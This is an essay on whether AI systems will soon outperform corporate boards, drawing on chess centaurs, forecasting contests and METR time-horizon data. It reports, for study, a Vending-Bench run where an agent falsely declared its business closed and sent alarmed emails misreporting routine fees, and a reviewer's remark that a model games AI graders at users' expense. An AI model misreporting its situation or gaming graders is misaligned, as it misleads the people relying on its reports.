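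Freestyle teams of humans and computers may have had a smaller advantage over computers alone than their tournament victories suggest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choice of move most often, 85 were by freestyle teams. But when Regan ranked the performances by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

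People in these teams mostly decided which program to follow when two disagreed, as Tyler Cowen explains in the Marginal Revolution post *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). They did not usually find better moves than the programs did. Choosing between programs didn't require a chess master, since two amateurs with ordinary desktop computers won a 2005 tournament against masters, some of whom had better machines, according to a trade article quoted in the mailing-list thread *centaur / reverse centaur*. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, cites evidence that once players had strong programs, traditional chess ability predicted results less well and skill in choosing and tuning the programs mattered more.

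If the same happened on boards, people would stay useful for a while after AI had passed them, but they might not be the same people who were most useful before. A director with excellent business judgement could become redundant before one who was good at noticing an AI's mistakes.

It is hard to say how long centaurs kept their advantage, because the large freestyle tournaments ended in 2008. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's estimate that the centaur era lasted "barely a decade" in chess and at most a year in Go. Branwen thinks it would have been shorter in chess if researchers had not lost interest in the game after Deep Blue.

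Human ideas lasted longest in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes using a move he had prepared before the game to beat the Russian champion in 2017, 11 years after Rybka passed Kasparov. Programs had missed the move because it seemed to lose a piece unless they searched deeply. The win shows that human work could still decide a game, but because his opponent was also a person who could use a program, it doesn't prove that Edwards and his computer would have beaten the best program running alone.

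Edwards blames the change on programs that use neural networks to evaluate positions. He won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins was due to a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses. In one game of the final, Edwards tried to force one of his opponent's pawns forward three squares, a slow plan that he believed the programs could not foresee. Forcing it forward one square took 37 moves. He thought the next square would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn.

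Since then, decisive games have almost vanished at this level. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, there were 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd championship, which started in 2022, and 136 draws and one win in the 2024 candidates' tournament. That win followed a blunder that was not among the program's top five suggestions. Cowen's post reports that programs have also taken over choosing between programs.

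Draws are ambiguous evidence, though. Better play produces more of them even among humans. The Spectator notes that fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, a person who slightly improved an almost perfect program would have no way to show it. Commenters on *Cyborg Periods*, an essay about the stage at which people and AI together outperform either alone, disagree about whether people are still useful in chess. One found no clear evidence that they had become useless, and pointed out that a player can always copy the program's move. Another replied that more computing power could probably replace whatever the person contributed.

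A fairer test would start from positions where one side has an advantage. The correspondence federation has begun to try this, according to the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), and one of the players expected very few draws. No company is run so well that a better decision would make no difference, so people might have room to contribute on a board for longer than they did in chess, provided that someone can tell their good ideas from their bad ones.

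That condition is hard to meet. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs by pairing Maia, a chess program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned only by playing itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone took 40 percent of the points against a fixed opponent and Leela alone took 35 percent. A strong chess program as manager raised the team's score to between 48 and 50 percent. A manager that had never learned chess, but was trained to recognise which partner did better in which positions, reached 54 percent. An "oracle" that looked ahead by simulating both partners and the opponent, which no real manager could do, reached 80 percent.

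When Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela somewhat stronger than Maia, the managers could still improve on Leela alone, but by less. When they made it much stronger, neither manager improved on it, though the oracle still found a considerable gain. Maia still had the better move in some positions, but these were now too rare for the managers to pick out. A board whose AI was far better than its directors could be in the same position. Overruling the AI would occasionally be right, but the directors would do it at the wrong times often enough to lose the benefit.

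Some people now apply the chess precedent to other work. *Nothing to Check*, an investor's blog post, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that software engineering is already in its "centaur phase" and that the phase may be very brief. A commenter on avturchin's post objected that one can't generalise from games where every player sees the whole position and has a limited set of moves. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had made the same generalisation when it favoured people. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection. In chess, a program always had all the information its human partner had, whereas a director may know something about the company that nobody has told the AI.

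## Tests of AI on the kind of work boards do

Researchers have begun to test AI on work closer to a board's than chess, such as discussing a business case, running a simulated company and forecasting events. In one experiment, an AI board outperformed six human boards, but only in the quality of its discussion. AI agents have a more mixed record at running simulated businesses, while the best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best human ones. As in chess, AI mostly gets the same information in these tests as the people it competes with, but a real board would not always give it equal access.

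### Six human boards and one AI board

The closest thing to a test of a whole board comes from INSEAD's Corporate Governance Centre and the Mack Institute for Innovation Management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. The lead researchers, Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton, gave seven boards the same business case and agenda. Six boards consisted of human executives and one of AI chatbots. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026), an article in the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors, reports that the meeting lasted two hours and produced a transcript.

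The AI board was a multi-agent simulation, in which several AI agents talked to one another without a person steering them. According to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the agents processed the case material instantly, followed standard board procedure and interacted through a structured memory, a store of information they could refer back to. Neither account names the language models or gives numerical scores, and without scores it is unclear how large the AI board's lead was.

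Independent experts and AI assessors rated all seven boards on eight criteria: the quality of the decision, how easily the company could implement it, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance. The human boards also assessed themselves.

The AI board did better on almost every criterion. Both sets of assessors thought that the human boards kept discussing options without settling on a strategy. The experts added that these boards seldom set concrete targets and made little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board reached clear resolutions, with next steps and contingency plans. It also cited figures from the documents and reconciled those that conflicted. It was weak on the informal and interpersonal side of governance, such as building trust.

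The experiment was small, with only one AI board meeting on one case. If all seven boards were equally good and the ratings depended on luck, the AI board would still come top on any one criterion about one time in seven. Coming top on most of the eight criteria is stronger evidence, but the ratings weren't independent, because the same assessors judged the same meeting and a well-organised discussion would raise most of the marks together. Running the AI board a hundred times on each of several cases would also have shown how often it reaches a terrible decision.

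Judging the boards by transcript may also have helped the AI board. People interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, which looks worse on paper than it sounds in the room, whereas chatbots produce finished prose. This may partly explain why assessors called the human discussions difficult to follow. AI assessors might also rate text like their own more highly, although the human experts agreed with them on decision quality.

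More importantly, the assessors rated how the boards deliberated, and no company carried out the decisions. A clear plan with targets can still be wrong, and a board that fails to agree on a bad acquisition may have protected its shareholders. The finding about preparation is more convincing because it doesn't depend on which decision was right.

Shekshnia and Yakubovich conclude, more cautiously than their article's title suggests, that AI boards won't replace human ones but can already rehearse a discussion, test options and reveal blind spots. Shekshnia described four uses to Stern. AI can summarise the board papers, or work out alternatives when management has proposed only one option. It can coach the meeting, for instance by telling the chair that someone has not had a chance to speak or that a good point got lost. In the most ambitious use, it takes part almost as a member, with a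 voice and the ability to ask to speak.

Yakubovich told Stern that he couldn't see when anyone would be sure that AI will act without major or obvious mistakes. He worries that a single mistake can escalate, and he expects much of people's future work to be being in the right place to catch it. His worry is a reason to give AI authority gradually, but the experiment did not measure how often the AI board made serious mistakes.

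### Running a simulated business

A simulated business produces results, such as profits and dismissals, so researchers don't have to rely on ratings. Cambridge Judge Business School describes an experiment that ran from February to July 2024, in which 344 people played a game about running a company. The researchers compared them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time.

heise online's *AI as boss* reports that GPT-4o beat the human participants on almost every measure. It designed appealing products, kept costs low and responded well to market signals. But the game's virtual board of directors dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed any of the students. GPT-4o adapted badly to the unexpected events the designers had included, such as the market slump of the coronavirus pandemic. The best students had grown their companies more cautiously and could change course. Business Insider likewise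 attributes the dismissal to "black swan" events, rare shocks that few people see coming.

An AI can therefore do better on most measures and still lose the company. But GPT-4o is more than two years old, and a current model might cope with the same shocks. The researchers concluded that AI could not take on a chief executive's full responsibility but could improve strategic planning and help prevent costly mistakes.

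The game may also have made the job too easy because its designers had already chosen which decisions mattered. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, points out that all the studies of this kind it knows of took place in artificial conditions. Real executives have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it, often with data that is missing or wrong.

In later tests, an AI agent runs a small business by making a long series of decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent operates one simulated vending machine. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent an email warning of imminent business failure, and then announced that the business had closed. The simulation kept charging a daily fee of $2. Because the agent believed the business no longer existed,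 it sent another urgent email reporting the fees as unauthorised.

The agent drew a false conclusion from a small practical problem and then treated that conclusion as fact, so even an ordinary fee looked like misconduct. This differs from bad judgement on a single question, and a board that asked such a system for only one opinion might never notice the weakness. The board could discover it too late if it let the system act between meetings.

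Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, but newer agents still struggle with harder versions of the task. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that draw on shared stock. Each restocking requires a paid visit, and the goods take time to arrive. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for stock control. This result doesn't show how the agents would compare with human managers, who might also do worse than the program.

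*AutoVend* is one of several recent tests in which an agent must wait for the consequences of its decisions. In MerchantBench, an online seller gets some feedback quickly and some late, and in E-Commerce Bench, several online shops share stock and receive their payments after a delay. These delays make it hard to tell which decision caused which result, a problem boards also face. But directors rarely make stocking decisions, so an AI that runs a shop badly could still give a board good advice about whether to own shops.

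### The Brier score

Forecasting is the best-measured skill that resembles board judgement. When directors approve an investment, they implicitly predict what customers, competitors and regulators will do. Forecasters, unlike directors, answer hundreds of questions and soon learn whether they were right.

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a board wants to know whether a regulator will approve its merger by the end of June. A director puts the chance at 80 percent and an AI puts it at 60 percent. If the regulator approves, the director scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the AI scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the regulator does not approve, the director scores 0.64 and the AI 0.36. A forecast of 50 percent scores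 0.25 either way.

Researchers average the scores over many questions because a sensible forecast can score badly on any one of them. The squaring gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If the true chance of approval is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who claims certainty of approval will score 0 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, for a worse expected score of 0.30.

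Some comparisons between AI and people use the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which always answering 50 percent scores 50 percent and perfect foresight scores 100 percent. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that the rescaling makes scores easier to read without changing how forecasters rank.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of contests between AI forecasting programs, or bots, and ten professional forecasters it selects. Both sides answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another, usually by taking each team's median forecast. It uses its own scoring rule, on which zero means the teams did equally well and a negative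 score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) show that the bots went from losing heavily to almost drawing level between mid-2025 and early 2026. The two seasons of 2026 don't show whether they are still gaining. Metaculus gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, so the bots might have been well behind then or already slightly ahead.

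The best individual people remained ahead of the best individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Metaculus notes that comparisons between individuals depend more on luck than comparisons between teams, but the best people came out ahead in both seasons.

A board might care as much about where the bots lose as about their average. In the spring the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close. This is the opposite of the worry that AI will make fewer but worse mistakes than people. The bots were ahead on questions with a numerical answer and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were too small to conclude much.

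Adding bots to a team helped only up to a point. The leading bot alone scored −4.51 in the spring, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A board that wanted to improve its judgement with AI would do better to find the few good systems than to consult dozens.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027, which suggests a gap of a little over a year between passing ordinary people and passing the best. The projections seem to be based on standard models that all receive the same prompt. Specialised bots were close to the professionals well before mid-2027, so the gap may be shorter for them, but they have not yet clearly passed the professionals.

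On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal forecasting contest, which has hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had together raised over $15 million.

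The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contests of how AI compares with the best people. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and it covers only four months. Entrants also score more the longer they are close to the answer, which should favour a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, a forecasting start-up whose AI came third in the spring Cup. But he changed his mind about AI within a year and now thinks it performs nearly as well as people. He used to think hard-to-define judgement was central to forecasting, but came to suspect that people often rely on it because proper analysis would take too long.

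### The dispute over superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that they could predict events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

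ForecastBench, the institute's test, uses dataset questions and market questions. Dataset questions, which are generated by programs, ask how a published series, such as a share price, will move. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May. By July a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

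Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how the same people would do now. The institute concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which improves their accuracy. Similarly, an AI could match an individual director without matching a whole board.

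These objections are good, but they don't explain the results of the Metaculus contests, in which the professionals were fresh and Metaculus combined their forecasts. Good Judgment cites those contests in its favour because the professionals had always won by a large margin, but that was no longer true in 2026.

Its other main objection is that AI may be copying prediction markets. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the market's current price for each market question, which is already a good forecast. The answers of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in a forum analysis of 527 ForecastBench entrants, found that 442 had scored worse than the price they were given. No entrant had reliably beaten it once he allowed for the number of entrants, since a few among hundreds will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median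 both came close to beating the price, so people had not clearly improved on the market either.

Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test in which an AI, relying heavily on market prices, predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut while the AI for a time put the chance below 90 percent. But when an event happens, a forecast of 90 percent gets a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a forecast of 100 percent, so it would take many such decisions to show a real advantage.

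Whether an AI copies other people's forecasts matters more to a board than to a trader, because no market sets a price on whether the company's new factory will open on time or its best engineer will resign. An AI that is accurate mainly because it copies would lose that advantage on the company's own affairs. It would have to work from internal records and what the staff told it, and none of these contests measures how well it can do that.

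Even so, an AI forecast can be useful before it is more accurate than those of the best human forecasters. Hindustan Times reports that an answer from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, whereas the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Few boards would commission superforecasters for an ordinary decision, so the realistic alternative to an AI forecast is usually the directors' own guess. Some organisations already pay for AI forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector.

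Human forecasters also use AI. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats the firm's AI as another professional he can consult. If the professionals in the Metaculus contests did something similar, the bots were competing with people who already had help from AI, and would have overtaken unaided people earlier.

### From a forecast to a decision

Directors mostly need to know what will happen if they choose one option over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls such questions conditional and reports that AI did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected AI to improve gradually. They thought it was still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person.

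A good conditional forecast can still mislead a board. Suppose directors ask how profits will change if they dismiss the chief executive. Companies that dismiss their chief executives are often already in trouble, so a forecaster may correctly predict low profits after a dismissal even if dismissal would help. The board wants to know what the dismissal itself would cause. A forecaster could try to answer that by forecasting profits with and without a dismissal under every combination of many other conditions, such as falling sales or an angry lender. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast, but an AI could do it.

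Nobody can check the result directly, since the company can't both keep and dismiss the same person. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what difference it makes, then compare that with the AI's forecast. However, the game leaves out much of what makes companies hard to predict.

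Long-term forecasts are even harder to test, because today's AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Riviere thinks people are still better at predicting events years away, but nobody has tested this rigorously.

An AI may also make a good forecast and then act on it badly. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, published the results of a contest in which 56 agents bet on football matches throughout the World Cup. With the same forecasts, 68 percent of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match those forecasts. The company also reports that in 24 percent of bets, an agent acted against the outcome that its reasoning most supported. Those bets were not necessarily mistakes, because betting on an unlikely winner can be sensible if the odds are generous enough. But the lost money suggests that many agents failed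 to make good use of their forecasts, and a board that let such a system allocate capital would take the same risk.

### Board duties that no experiment has tested

No known experiment has tested whether AI can judge when to remove a chief executive. The virtual board in the Cambridge game dismissed GPT-4o, but that board was part of the simulation, and its own judgment was not being tested. A proper test would have to compare an AI's recommendation with those of experienced directors who had seen the same evidence, and researchers would then have trouble determining who was right. The test would also leave out persuading a divided board to accept the result and telling the chief executive.

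AI's ability to detect concealment by management is also untested. In the INSEAD and Wharton experiment, the AI board was good at reconciling figures that disagreed. That would help a director notice a problem, but a discrepancy may be the only sign that managers are hiding something, and a director who finds an innocent explanation too quickly will miss the fraud. Researchers could test this by giving human directors and AI a mixture of honest board papers and papers written to mislead. Papers from famous scandals would not work well, because a model may have read about the scandal in training.

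The experiments also have not covered choosing a new chief executive, setting executive pay or keeping the confidence of staff and shareholders in a crisis. These duties depend partly on what people are willing to tell a director, and therefore on trust, which the assessors found lacking in the AI board. They also involve working with the same people for several years. An AI that detected misleading papers in a single trial might do much worse on a real board, where managers could learn from meeting to meeting which figures it checks.

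## The case that AI overtakes directors within months of parity

AI has not yet matched directors at the whole job, so nobody can observe how soon afterwards it will overtake them. People who expect this to take only months have to argue from how AI improves in general. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI.
2. AI improves quickly compared with the gap between an ordinary director and an excellent one.
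3. The improvement extends to judgement that is hard to score.
4. Nothing slows progress once AI reaches the human level, and AI that does AI research may speed it up.

The argument fails if any of these is false. For instance, if progress slowed at the human level, people and AI could share the work for years.

### Whether progress stops at the human level

Computers are not limited to human ability. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a developer can give an AI system more chips, more data or more time on each question. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they had passed the best players.

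Language models can learn to do better than the people they first imitated, because developers now also train them with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In coding or maths, an attempt succeeds if the program runs or the proof is valid, even if no person would have thought of it. This weakens the main reason to doubt that AI will soon overtake directors, which is that language models learn largely from what people have written, and a model that could only predict what a good director would say next could not say anything better. But where only people can grade the answers, they may not recognise one that is better than their own, and progress could stall near their level.

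AI might also pass the best directors but be unable to improve much beyond them. Suppose luck affects acquisitions so much that even perfect use of the available information would get only 75 decisions in 100 right, and that the best director gets 72. An AI could overtake her, but never by more than three decisions in 100, so the company would lose little by keeping her. AI would still not stop at human level, but passing it would matter less than proponents of the overtaking view assume.

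### How fast AI improves

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

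The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the starting year. METR (2026) published these doubling times in January. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days, or about 7 months | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

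Poleg, who tracks METR's results, reports a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 in METR's more recent data. The January figure, also measured from 2023, was almost identical, so the difference from 89 days doesn't mean that progress has slowed.

METR measures how long a task must be, in human working time, for a model to fail it half the time, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest.

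The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A week later, the estimate from the larger task set was 5 hours 20 minutes.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the estimated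 doubling time could be wrong.

METR updated its results in November 2026. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

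### How far apart directors are

How soon AI passes the best directors also depends on how far ahead of ordinary ones they are. Suppose researchers could measure directors as METR measures AI, by their "horizon", the length of problem they get right half the time. If AI's horizon doubled every 89 days, AI could go from matching an ordinary director to matching an excellent one within six months only if the excellent director's horizon were at most 4.2 times as long as the ordinary director's. The limit would be 2.6 times at AI's doubling rate since 2023, and 1.9 times at its rate since 2019.

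Nobody knows the real ratio. Directors' problems are hard to measure by length, and an excellent director may differ from an ordinary one mainly in which problems she notices. The premise could therefore hold at the fastest rate but not the slowest, or at none of them.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but ten more points on a test, or another doubling of the time horizon, may be a large gain in capability at one stage and a small one at another. If so, it makes little sense to call the human range "narrow" on such measures.

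The overtaking view can partly survive this objection. We need only a ranking at two dates, not a scale, to say that AI passed the best director eight months after the average one. But we can only say this afterwards. To predict the eight months in advance, we have to assume that the next stretch will be about as hard as the last, which Lewis questions.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid doubling of time horizons since 2024 may have come from models moving through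 the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

### From succeeding half the time to succeeding reliably

A board would not rely on an adviser that gets half its analyses wrong. METR also calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50 percent horizon was 289 minutes, 10.7 times as long, so the 80 percent horizon had to double 3.4 times (log₂ 10.7) to match it.

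If the 80 percent horizon doubles as fast as the 50 percent one, an AI that could do a five-hour task half the time would need about 10 more months to do it four times in five at 89 days per doubling, 14 months at four months per doubling, and 24 months at seven.

The same method gives a rough idea of higher reliability. METR's curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, H is the 50 percent horizon, and b measures how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. For p = 0.8 the left side is 1.39, so b is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by about a third. For p = 0.98 the left side is 3.89, which puts the 98 percent horizon 9.6 doublings below the 50 percent horizon, at 22 seconds.

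METR warned in a January note that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because failures are damaging or hard to spot. Many board decisions fit that description. But nobody has measured horizons at that level. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones, so the 98 percent figures here are only what the curve implies.

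Errors in the task lengths probably make the gap between models' 50 and 80 percent horizons look too large. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though it could not rule out that the horizons would stay the same. With those corrections, Opus 4.5's two horizons would differ by 2.6 doublings instead of 3.4.

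| Doubling time | Months to 80 percent reliability | The same, with METR's rough correction | Months to 98 percent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 months | 14 | 11 | 38 |
| 7 months | 24 | 18 | 67 |

All these figures assume that the two horizons grow at the same rate. METR says their trends have been very similar, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because METR calculates both horizons from the same simple curve. Better results on long tasks can even lower the calculated 80 percent horizon. The figures also assume that a board needs the stated reliability. If human directors are right only 60 percent of the time on some kind of problem, AI will pass them well before it reaches 80 percent.

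On METR's tests, the next models improved faster than the example predicts. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows a version of METR's chart on which Claude Mythos Preview has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours in early 2026. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours takes about 3.2 of the 3.4 doublings required, and METR added the two models to its chart less than five months apart. But Mythos is at the edge of what METR can measure.

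Naam thinks such charts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates the 80 percent horizon on real research work inside AI companies at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives a horizon 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because the people METR timed did not know the projects and may have needed up to ten times as long as an expert in the field.

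If the horizon on real work were doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only 20 months. Naam's more important finding is that this horizon grew much more slowly. OpenAI's figure at 80 percent success rose far less from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or well-known forecasts predicted.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures gives a similar result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses through the middle of each range, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

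The 80 percent result is fragile. The 80 percent horizon for March would be 17 minutes if that month's success rate on the longer tasks were 12 percent instead of 13, and 9 minutes if it were 14 percent. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the models improved. But if the result is roughly right, AI's ability to succeed some of the time is improving much faster than its ability to succeed reliably. An AI could then match directors' typical performance and still take several years to become safe to use without supervision.

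### Judgement that is hard to score

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. A director's work is seldom like that. METR says its horizons do not cover all intellectual work, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

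Recent AI progress has come largely in work that is easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capabilities, mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

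METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. The success of a company's strategy is also ill-defined and slow to confirm.

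These tests count against the idea that AI improves at everything together. Designing a useful evaluation is somewhat like deciding what a board should ask its managers, since both require a sense of which facts would change a decision. But METR's researchers were judging designs for their own specialised work, and an ordinary director might not have designed a useful evaluation either. The results therefore show that AI is behind expert researchers at this kind of judgement, but don't establish that it is behind directors.

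thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a blogger's review of an OpenAI model from November 2026, describes the same unevenness in daily use. He credits the model with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it is good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user meant. A board would have particular trouble with that weakness. If directors can't tell good strategic advice from advice written to impress them, a system could appear to have overtaken them when it had not.

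Supporters of the overtaking view can reply that METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with longer or shorter horizons. AI's horizon for operating a computer from images of its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than its horizon for software. At four months per doubling, that gap is a delay of 21 to 27 months. If AI's judgement scores low today but improves at the same rate, AI will match directors later than it matches programmers, but it may then overtake them just as quickly.

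AI does not always do worse at soft work than at coding. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69 percent of communication tasks and 58 percent of analytical ones between August and October, but only 43 percent of work on research infrastructure. Some of the communication and analytical tasks may have been shorter, however. The article also reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning, and that work that appears finished can need substantial correction.

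The near-draw between AI and professional forecasters is more favourable to the overtaking view, but forecasts have clear scores. Nobody has yet shown that AI improves rapidly at judgement that has no score, and the argument depends most on rapid improvement in that part of a director's job.

### AI that does AI research

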